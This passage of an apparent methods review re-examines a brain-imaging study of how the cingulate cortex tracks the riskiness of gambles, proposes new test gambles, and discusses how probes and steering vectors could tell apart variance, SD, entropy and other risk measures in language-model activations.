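| Gamble | Payoffs (probabilities) | Loss probability | Entropy | Range | Variance | Printed variance |
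|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 (0.1), 30 (0.8), 90 (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.92 | 120 | 720 | 240 |
| 2 | −65 (0.1), 30 (0.8), 125 (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.92 | 190 | 1,805 | 601.66 |
| 3 | −8 (0.25), 30 (0.5), 68 (0.25) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 76 | 722 | 240 |
| 4 | −30 (0.25), 30 (0.5), 90 (0.25) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 120 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 5 | −23 (0.13), 0 (0.82), 660 (0.05) | 0.13 | 0.83 | 683 | 20,948 | 6,982.72 |

Apart from rounding, the printed variances are a third of the usual values. Averaging the three terms p(x − EV)² instead of adding them would produce this difference. The difference is harmless because dividing every variance by 3 leaves all correlations unchanged, and the researchers standardised the regressor anyway.

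Two published details give good reason to trust the reconstruction. These payoffs give exactly the printed skewness of the fifth gamble, 12,460,227.5, if one cubes the distances from the EV and does not divide by SD³. *The PRO model accounts for the anterior cingulate cortex role in risky decision-making* (Woo, Azab and colleagues, 2021) reuses the data and reports payoffs from −65 to 660.

### The correlations in the set

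The next table shows how the measures correlate across the five gambles. The worst payoff is the largest possible loss written as a negative number, so a higher value means a smaller loss.

| Measure | Correlation with variance | With loss probability | With worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | −0.26 | 0.18 |
| Loss probability | −0.26 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Worst payoff | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1 |
| SD and CV | 0.995 | −0.26 | 0.11 |
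| Range | 0.99 | −0.36 | 0.06 |
| Skewness | 0.998 | −0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best payoff | 0.998 | −0.31 | 0.14 |
| Entropy | −0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The SD also correlates with the range at 0.99.

Fukunaga and colleagues state that no two of their three measures have an R² above 0.001. The table gives R² values of 0.36 for loss probability and worst payoff, 0.07 for variance and loss probability, and 0.03 for variance and worst payoff. Neither dividing the variances by 3 nor writing losses as positive numbers, which only reverses signs, can explain the difference. The regressors describe the chosen option, which was a sure amount half the time, but if sure amounts count as zero on all three measures, the R² values across all trials are still 0.21, 0.06 and 0.05.

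Other correlations in the article agree with the reconstruction. The article reports a correlation of 0.998 between variance and the best payoff, and it reports that entropy and loss probability share 92.4 per cent of their variation, compared with 93 per cent in the reconstructed gambles. It does not explain why its correlations among the three main measures differ from the reconstructed ones. The calculation could contain a mistake, or the correlations may refer to something other than the printed values.

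The discrepancy has only a modest effect on the results. In a regression with all three measures, the VIF is 1.3 for variance, 2.0 for loss probability and 1.9 for the worst payoff. Correlation with the other measures therefore makes the standard error for loss probability about 40 per cent larger. With only the first four gambles, the worst payoff had a VIF of about 40, so adding the fifth gamble separates the three measures, although they remain correlated.

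### One gamble provides nearly all the variance

The more serious problem is that the variance regressor does little more than mark the fifth gamble. A variable that is 1 for this gamble and 0 for the other four correlates with variance at 0.998. Skewness is such a variable, since the first four gambles are symmetric and so have zero skewness. Anything else peculiar to the fifth gamble would fit the scans about equally well, including its rare $660 prize and the fact that it usually pays nothing.

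Fukunaga and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the activity could reflect skewness, the largest possible win or some other property of the fifth gamble. They also limit their conclusions to these particular gambles and hesitate to claim that the brain computes variance in the mathematical sense. They do not discuss the SD, CV or range as alternatives, although all three fit as well as variance does.

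They consider a response to the large prize less likely, because earlier studies linked the value of the chosen option to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and not to the dorsal cingulate. Later work from the same laboratory provides weak evidence against this argument. Purcell, Jahn and colleagues (2021), in *Neural correlates of visual attention during risky decision evidence integration*, tracked the eye movements of 18 people who chose between sure amounts and even-chance gambles. The dorsal cingulate was more active when people looked at a gamble's prize than when they looked at its penalty, but the difference was significant only in an analysis restricted to the cingulate.

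Skewness is a less convincing explanation if the cingulate responds to the same quantity in other experiments. Christopoulos and colleagues found a stronger cingulate response to a gamble of 10 or 90 points than to one of 40 or 60, although both have zero skewness. However, the riskier gamble also had a wider range and a larger top prize.

The sure amounts are another possible explanation. Because participants disliked the fifth gamble, the adjustment procedure paired it with low sure amounts. The researchers found no effect of the sure amount when they added it to their model, but when they entered it before the other measures, it had a significant effect in an area that includes the cingulate. They reply that the sure amounts were low only because the variance was high, so variance is the driving factor. But a region that responds to low sure amounts does not represent variance, even if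 high variance made the amounts low. Participants may also have disliked the fifth gamble for a reason other than its variance, such as its 82 per cent chance of winning nothing.

The fifth gamble's pie chart looked different from the others, which could also have affected the results. The largest area in which activity changed with variance was centred on the lingual gyrus, a visual region, where activity fell as variance rose. There is no obvious reason why variance itself would have this effect.

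### The evidence against loss probability and entropy

Entropy and loss probability correlate at 0.96 in this set, so finding no effect of loss probability also counts against entropy. The fifth gamble has the lowest entropy, so a region that responded more strongly to higher entropy would have been least active for it, but the researchers found the opposite in the cingulate.

The evidence against loss probability is limited because loss probability varied only between 0.1 and 0.25. The largest loss varied between $8 and $65, while the best payoff went up to $660. A brain region that responds to possible losses might show little difference between these gambles, especially when losing only means a slightly smaller bonus. Fukunaga and colleagues warn that some brain regions may represent loss probability or largest loss despite the null results. They add that adjusting the sure amounts until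 people were nearly indifferent may have weakened the response to losses.

### Using the scans that exist

The first four gambles allow a test that does not depend on the fifth. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same loss probability and entropy, as do gambles 3 and 4. All four are symmetric, with a most likely payoff of $30. The SD is about 27 in gambles 1 and 3 and about 42 in gambles 2 and 4. If the cingulate follows variance or SD, it should respond more strongly to gamble 2 than to gamble 1, and to gamble 4 than to gamble 3. If it follows skewness, its response should not differ within either pair.

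The expected differences are small, however. If activity grows in proportion to variance, it should rise only a nineteenth as much from gamble 1 to gamble 2 as from gamble 1 to gamble 5. If it grows in proportion to the SD, the fraction should be between a seventh and an eighth. A null result would therefore mean little. A clear difference would be good evidence against skewness, but it would not rule out the range or the best payoff, which also rise within both pairs.

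### A model that produces the result without calculating variance

Woo and colleagues propose a model of how the cingulate could respond to variance, in which each unit has a preferred payoff and responds less to payoffs further from it. If two possible payoffs are close together, they activate some of the same units, and these units' response to the pair is smaller than the sum of their responses to each payoff alone. Payoffs that are far apart activate different units, so total activity is higher.

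After the researchers fitted the model to the average certainty equivalents of the five gambles, its total activity was much more closely related to variance than to loss probability or the largest loss. But the model doesn't calculate variance. Its total activity depends on how much its responses to the payoffs overlap, and the fifth gamble's payoffs are especially far apart. A regression on these five gambles would therefore attribute activity to variance when it actually depends on a different kind of spread.

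Woo and colleagues also analysed 129 cingulate neurons from two macaques that gambled for tokens. They related each neuron's activity to seven quantities during the wait between choice and outcome. More neurons than expected by chance tracked variance, but the same was true of the EV, the largest possible win and entropy. The largest win is therefore a serious alternative to variance in monkeys too, and the entropy result differs from the null result in people.

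Neither follow-up is an independent replication. Woo and colleagues used the same human scans, and Purcell and colleagues asked a different question and used only even-chance gambles.

### Four gambles that would help to decide

A new experiment could keep the five gambles and add four others, all with an EV of $30:

| Added gamble | Payoffs (probabilities) | SD | Range | Skewness | Best payoff | Loss probability |
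|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −175 (0.25), 30 (0.5), 235 (0.25) | 145 | 410 | 0 | 235 | 0.25 |
| Mirror image | −600 (0.05), 60 (0.82), 83 (0.13) | 145 | 683 | −4.1 | 83 | 0.05 |
| Low-variance, skewed | −10 (0.1), 24 (0.85), 212 (0.05) | 43 | 222 | 3.7 | 212 | 0.1 |
| Intermediate | −90 (0.25), 30 (0.5), 150 (0.25) | 85 | 240 | 0 | 150 | 0.25 |

**Symmetric.** This gamble and the fifth both have an SD of 145 and almost the same variance, so they should produce the same response if activity follows variance or SD. The increase in response over gamble 1 should be about half as large as the fifth gamble's if activity follows the range, and about a quarter as large as the fifth gamble's if it follows the best payoff. If activity follows skewness, the response should be no stronger than to the first four gambles.

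Reflecting the fifth gamble around its EV preserves its variance, SD, range and entropy but reverses its skewness and removes the large prize. A strong response to the reflected gamble would therefore be evidence against skewness and the prize as explanations. However, people could also be responding to the possible loss of $600. The symmetric gamble helps check this because its largest loss is much smaller.

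The new low-variance, skewed gamble has nearly the same SD as gamble 2 and the same loss probability, but gamble 2 has no skewness. If the cingulate responds to skewness, it should be much more active for the new gamble. If it responds to variance, its activity should be almost the same for both.

None of the original gambles has an SD between 43 and 144. For the intermediate gamble, a response proportional to variance should fall about a third of the way from its value for gamble 1 to its value for gamble 5, while a response proportional to SD should fall about halfway.

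Across all nine gambles, variance correlates with skewness at −0.14 instead of 0.998, and with the best payoff at 0.55. Three gambles now have an SD of about 145, so the variance regressor no longer depends on a single gamble. SD and range still correlate at 0.92, so directly comparing the symmetric gamble with the fifth gamble is the better test of those two measures. With 180 trials, each gamble would appear 20 times instead of 36, so the experiment would probably need more participants or longer sessions.

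## Comparing the definitions in a language model's activations

A language model is convenient for this comparison because researchers can show it thousands of gambles, record all of its units, and alter its activations to see whether its choices change. Yet no preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare variance, SD, CV and entropy directly in the activations of a language model or a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns from rewards by trial and error). The closest studies all address other questions, though a search of preprints can miss journal articles.

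### Recording the activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and processes them in a series of layers. Each token has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. The researcher must choose which wordings of the input to use and at which layers and tokens to record the vector.

Each gamble should appear in several wordings, to separate responses to the gamble from responses to a phrase. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* independently varies the phrasing of the probabilities, the layout of the options, the background sentences and their tone. However, its basic prompt includes the gamble's expected value. A test of risk codes should omit such lines, because a network can copy a number from the prompt without calculating it.

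*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recordings from the token just before the model's answer, taken at the embedding (the token's vector before any layer has processed it) and after each of 80 layers. The embedding serves as a check, since nothing about the model's choice should be readable there. However, this check does not rule out a later layer merely copying the payoffs from earlier in the prompt. If every prompt ends with the same word, the embedding at that point is always the same, whether or not later layers copy the payoffs.

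The choice of which token's activations to record also matters. In *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a language model read long financial documents while researchers tracked 24 features of its activations that respond to sentences about risk. In documents of about 2,000 tokens, these features were roughly 60 times as active at the place where a risk was stated as in a neutral document. At the token where the model made its decision, they were no more active than for a neutral document, even at document lengths where the risk affected the decision, so the information must have reached the decision in a form that these features did not capture. It is therefore safer to record activations both at the end of the gamble's description and just before the answer.

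### Fitting and comparing the encoding models

The comparison needs several encoding models for every unit in a layer:

1. A baseline model contains the EV and any properties of the prompt that could pass for risk, such as its length.
2. One model per definition adds a single measure of risk to the baseline.
3. A joint model adds all the measures at once.
4. A series of reduced models each leave one measure out of the joint model.

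The researcher fits these models on some of the gambles and calculates their R² on the rest. All wordings of a gamble have to stay on the same side of this split, or the test will include reworded versions of gambles used for fitting. The researcher should also use a separate set of gambles to choose the layer, because 40 layers and six definitions give 240 comparisons, and the best of 240 will look good by chance.

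Suppose that a unit follows the SD, which explains 60 per cent of its activity, and that the other candidate is the range. To keep the example simple, the baseline explains nothing. With plenty of data, the results depend on how strongly the two measures correlate in the gamble set:

| Correlation | R² of SD alone | R² of range alone | R² of both | Lost without SD | Lost without range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
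| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0 |

When two measures correlate at 0.99, removing either one from the joint model barely worsens its fit, because the other carries nearly the same information. If the joint model fits much better than the baseline but removing any single measure makes little difference, the network responds to risk, and we cannot tell from these gambles which definition it follows.

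It helps to work out in advance how large a difference to expect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this for language models that read sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. It compares the hypothesis that the activations track the probability of each hidden state with the hypothesis that they track only the predictions for the next token. Across the processes, the first hypothesis's advantage in the probes' R² followed the theoretical prediction. For one process the two hypotheses are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can separate them, and the observed advantage was zero. An advantage there would have pointed to a fault in the method. A pair of risk measures that coincide exactly in some of the gambles can serve as the same kind of check.

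### What a successful variance probe leaves open

Even in a set where the definitions correlate weakly, a probe can recover the variance from a network that has never calculated it, because the activations probably contain the payoffs and probabilities given in the prompt. Detailed numerical information is evidently easy to find in activations. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that probes can recover the mean and median of a model's numerical prediction before the model has written any digits.

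In an even-chance gamble, the SD is half the difference between the two payoffs. A linear probe can compute this difference, so it will recover the SD perfectly from a network that stores only the payoffs. A linear probe for variance will do slightly worse because it cannot square the difference. The researcher may then conclude that the network encodes the SD in preference to the variance, when it encodes neither.

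The gambles that pay 0, 50 or 100 with random probabilities have a similar problem. Let s be p₁ + p₃, the probability of an extreme payoff, and let d be p₃ − p₁. The variance divided by 2,500 is then s − d². If the activations contain only the three probabilities, a linear probe can use s but not d². With all combinations of probabilities equally likely, s has a variance of 1/18, s − d² has a variance of 1/20, and their covariance is 1/30. The probe therefore reaches an R² of

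(1/30)² / (1/18 × 1/20) = 0.40

The R² for entropy is zero. Swapping any two probabilities leaves entropy unchanged, so entropy has the same covariance with all three. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, these covariances add up to zero, so each is zero. A network that only stores the probabilities would therefore appear to encode variance but not entropy.

A fair comparison needs a second probe of the same form that takes the printed payoffs and probabilities as input instead of the activations. Only the amount by which the first probe outperforms the second is evidence that the network has calculated something. For encoding models, the equivalent is to include the payoffs and probabilities in the baseline. This works only if the gambles are varied enough. In even-chance gambles, the two payoffs determine the SD exactly, so the SD adds nothing to the baseline.

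A probe's weights are also a poor guide to where a quantity is encoded. If one unit carries the variance plus some noise and another carries only the noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Both units get large weights, although the second contains no information about variance.

### Changing the gambles after fitting

The strongest test is to fit a probe on one set of gambles and apply it to a changed set without refitting. Suppose the first set contains only even-chance gambles with an EV of 200 points. SD, CV and range are then proportional, so a probe for one also works for the other two. Applying the probe to the changed set shows which of the three the activations track.

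The next table starts from a gamble with an even chance of 120 or 280. It shows the factor by which activity should change if it is proportional to each measure.

| New gamble | SD | Variance | CV | Range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs doubled: 240 or 560 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 points added: 320 or 480 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| New probabilities: 120 (0.9) or 280 (0.1) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.47 |

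The change in probabilities is necessary because a network that stores only the two payoffs passes the first two tests for an SD code. Like the SD, the difference between the payoffs doubles when both payoffs double and stays the same when both rise by 200. When the probabilities change, the difference still stays the same, but the SD falls by 40 per cent.

Predictions of no change are the most reliable because they do not depend on how activity relates to the measure. If activity follows the SD, adding 200 points to every outcome should leave it unchanged, whether it grows in proportion to the SD, with its logarithm or in some other way. The difference between doubling and quadrupling does depend on that relationship, so it is weaker evidence. To support a prediction of no change, the researcher needs a narrow confidence interval around zero. The same activity also has to respond to one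 of the other changes, because activity that never changes fits none of the measures.

The predictions may all fail because the model handles larger numbers differently. The original set should therefore include several levels of EV, so that the new payoffs are not far outside the range used for fitting.

### Properties of the prompt that can pass for risk

All payoffs in the table above have three digits because tokens can affect activations in ways unrelated to risk.

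| Property | How it can look like risk | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| EV | Activity that peaks at a middling EV can look like variance | Use every level of risk at every level of EV, and give each EV level its own term in the baseline |
| Digits | At an EV of 100, a riskier gamble is more likely to have payoffs with two and three digits | Use payoffs with equally many digits, or add the number of tokens to the baseline |
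| Size of the printed numbers | At a constant EV, the largest number grows with the SD | Print the same gamble as $1.20 or $2.80 and as 120 or 280 cents |
| Number of outcomes | More outcomes usually mean a higher entropy | Hold the number at three and vary the probabilities |
| Prompt length | More outcomes take more words | Use short and long wordings of every gamble |

Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the standard deviation of the printed numbers by 100 without changing the standard deviation in money. If activity changes sharply, it tracks the printed numbers rather than their monetary value. The switch doesn't test the coefficient of variation or entropy, because both are the same in dollars and cents.

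The order of the payoffs is another property to vary. Zhu and colleagues always listed the $100 payoff first, then $50, then $0, so a unit that responds to the first percentage in the prompt could appear to track the chance of the best payoff.

### Directions built from preferences

Zhu and colleagues steered Gemma by adding vectors to its activations. They derived these steering vectors from the model's preferences, not from a definition of risk. After each choice between two gambles, they kept the one Gemma chose and replaced the other with a random one. If the probability of choosing a gamble equals its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of both, the gambles that Gemma keeps appear in proportion to their attractiveness. The researchers then predicted this attractiveness from the activations with a Lasso regression, which sets many weights to zero, and used the weights as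 the steering vector. For a second vector, they asked Gemma how much it would pay for each gamble.

Both targets mix EV with dispersion. Suppose Gemma would pay the EV of a gamble minus 0.01 times its variance. This is strong risk aversion, since it makes an even chance of $0 or $100 worth only $25. Across these gambles, the EV has a variance of 417, the risk penalty has a variance of 31, and the two are uncorrelated. The EV therefore accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in what Gemma would pay, so a direction that encoded only EV would fit the target closely.

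EV also dominates other models' choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the gamble in 99 per cent of trials when its EV was higher than the sure option's and in 3 per cent when it was lower. GPT-4o-mini was less sensitive to EV, choosing the gamble in 83 and 54 per cent of these trials respectively. When the EVs were equal, seven models chose the gamble in between 14 and 57 per cent of trials in the study's main setting. Only these equal-EV trials measure a taste for risk separately from EV, so a preference-based vector for risk should come from choices like them.

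To record activations, Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma to say in one word how much the gamble appealed to it, so the activations may largely reflect appeal rather than risk. In all four of their test gambles, the risky option also has the larger printed amount, so steering that favoured large numbers would look like steering towards risk.

The vector from payments and the vector from choices differ more than their similar effects suggest. They come from the same activations and only their targets are different, yet they correlate at −0.63 in layer 1, 0.04 in layer 10 and 0.64 in layer 41. Both moved Gemma's choices most in layer 39. But when Zhu and colleagues steered Gemma's ratings of 150 risky activities, such as bungee jumping, the vector from payments worked best in layer 28 and the vector from choices in layer 8. These results give little evidence that Gemma has a single internal measure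 of risk that both choices and ratings use.

Regressing the same recordings on EV, variance and entropy could separate variance from entropy, since the two are only moderately correlated in this set, but it could not separate variance from SD.

### Surface cues and single tasks

The effect of steering vectors can also come from features of a task that merely accompany risk. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of building steering vectors in four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models chose how many cards to turn over in one task and how many times to pump up a balloon in the other, at the risk of losing what they had gained.

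Vectors built from instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible, changed both the models' behaviour and their answers to questionnaires about risk. The researchers then built twelve directions for surface cues, including task wording, answer format and large quantities. From each steering vector x they subtracted its component along these directions:

x − Σ(x · q)q

Here the q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the twelve directions. After the subtraction, the instruction vectors kept 32 per cent of their effect on behaviour (confidence interval 18 to 47 per cent). Most of the loss came from the quantity cues, so the vectors had apparently worked mainly by making the models give larger numbers.

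Vectors built from a model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect after the same subtraction. But a vector built from one task kept only 7 per cent of its effect on the other task, so it did not capture a general tendency to take risks. Descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none.

The 32 per cent is hard to interpret as the share due to risk, because taking more risk in both tasks means giving a larger number. Removing the quantity cues may therefore also remove part of a real response to risk, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. Even without this problem, the tasks could not show which definition of risk a direction represents. For example, a balloon might be equally likely to burst at any of ten pumps and earn one point per pump unless it bursts. Planning five pumps instead of one raises the EV from 0.9 to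 2.5, the SD from 0.3 to 2.5, the CV from 0.33 to 1, the entropy from 0.47 to 1 bit and the range from 1 to 5. A direction that leads to more pumps could represent any of these quantities, or just the size of the number given.

The wording of prompts can create a link between activations and behaviour even when no one intervenes on the activations. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. They built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as open or as settled. The direction correctly sorted 91 per cent of the pairs in a second set. Prompts that scored one SD higher on it also led to wagers 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

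This link disappeared once the analysis controlled for the topic, the size and sign of the earlier outcome, the source of the prompt and its role in the pair. The difference in wagers fell to 5 francs (p = 0.78). The last control may be too strict. If a prompt's role means whether it describes an open or a settled outcome, controlling for it removes most of what the direction was built to measure. Steering avoids this problem, but adding the direction left the median wager unchanged at every strength, and adding its opposite did not reverse the small changes in the average. Walsh and Barkett tested only one layer of one small model, so another layer might give a different result.

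### Where a variance can come from

Finding a risk measure in a model's activations is not evidence of a risk code if the prompt states that measure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments and found all of them risk averse. The prompts state each investment's expected return and SD, so any probe would find the SD in the activations. The study also assumes that utility is a quadratic function of these two numbers and does not compare the SD with other measures.

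Such menus could still help to compare SD and CV in behaviour. In Buchanan and Foster's example, one option offers a return of 5 per cent with an SD of 10, and the other offers 12 per cent with an SD of 20. The second is riskier by SD but less risky by CV (1.67 against 2). The researchers also found that moving an option within the menu can change how much a model values it, so the order has to vary.

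Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained linear probes to predict a mean and a variance for the utility of each outcome. This variance describes how inconsistently a model chooses, not how spread out a gamble's payoffs are. Outcomes that involve no gamble, such as "You receive a pet parrot", also have one. The study also tested whether models value a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, and larger models came closer to this rule. A model that follows the rule can be risk averse without measuring dispersion. For example, if the utility of an amount is its square root, an even chance of $0 or $100 has an average utility of 5, the same as a sure $25, although its average payoff is $50.

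In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), researchers increased a feature associated with risk aversion while a model chose between US Treasury bonds and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The two investments differ in expected return, spread, chance of loss and reputation, so we can't tell from a change in the model's choice which of these the feature affects. The researchers also warn that telling a model to be more risk averse can alter its representation of other economic concepts, so such instructions are a poor way to locate a model's representation of risk.

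Designers can also build a variance estimate into a network. The reinforcement-learning network in *EXPOSURE* (2026) has one output for the expected return of an action and another for the variance of that return, and it is trained to make both accurate. This design does not show which measure a network would develop by itself, but it makes the network a useful positive control. If the encoding models cannot identify variance in the layers just before the variance output, failing to find it in a language model is only weak evidence that it is absent. Researchers could also train small networks to output the SD or the CV and check that the procedure distinguishes the measures.

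### Directions that a model uses

A measure of risk can be readable from a model's activations without affecting the model's choices. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which bet money on a simulated slot machine and in two other games. The main indicator was the share of its balance that a model bet in each round.

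The same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance. A $10 bet is 10 per cent of $100 but 25 per cent of $40, so activations that track the balance can seem to track a taste for risk. The researchers therefore used a separate model to predict each indicator from the balance and the round number, and kept only the variation that model could not predict. They refitted this correction on each training set and never split a game between training and test data. Their readout then predicted the remaining variation from 200 features of the activations. R² was 0.17 in Gemma and 0.11 in LLaMA for the slot machine, and between 0.07 and 0.27 in the other games. These effects were small but clearly above chance.

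The slot machine returns three times the bet with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. For a bet of b dollars, the EV is −0.1b, the SD is 1.37b and the range is 3b. These are all proportional to the bet, but the entropy, the loss probability and the CV are the same for every bet. So a readout of bet size cannot separate SD, range and EV, and it cannot test the other three measures. One of the other games is better for this comparison because its gambles with the highest and lowest variance have the same expected loss. A shift from one to the other cannot be due to EV, but it could be due to variance, SD, range or the absolute CV.

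When Lee and colleagues added their readout's direction to the activations, the bets did not change. Adding a direction built from the difference between bold and cautious rounds did change the bets in both models, and removing it lowered the average share of the balance that the models bet by 0.037 in Gemma and 0.052 in LLaMA. The researchers picked the layers where this direction had the largest effect, which may exaggerate the effect, although it was also larger than that of random directions in the same layers. Since bold rounds are rounds with large bets, the direction may again represent a quantity more than a risk.

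A similar intervention could complete the comparison of definitions. The researcher would add a candidate direction at the tokens that describe one of two gambles with equal EVs. The model would answer A or B, so that a push towards larger numbers has no direct effect on the answer. The model's scores for the two letters would show how strong its preference is, even when its choice does not change. If the model is risk averse and uses the measure that the direction represents, that gamble should become less attractive to it. Random directions of the same size, and directions for the EV and the largest payoff, would serve as controls.

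The direction also has to come from gambles on which the definitions differ. Otherwise, a successful intervention will support several of them at once.
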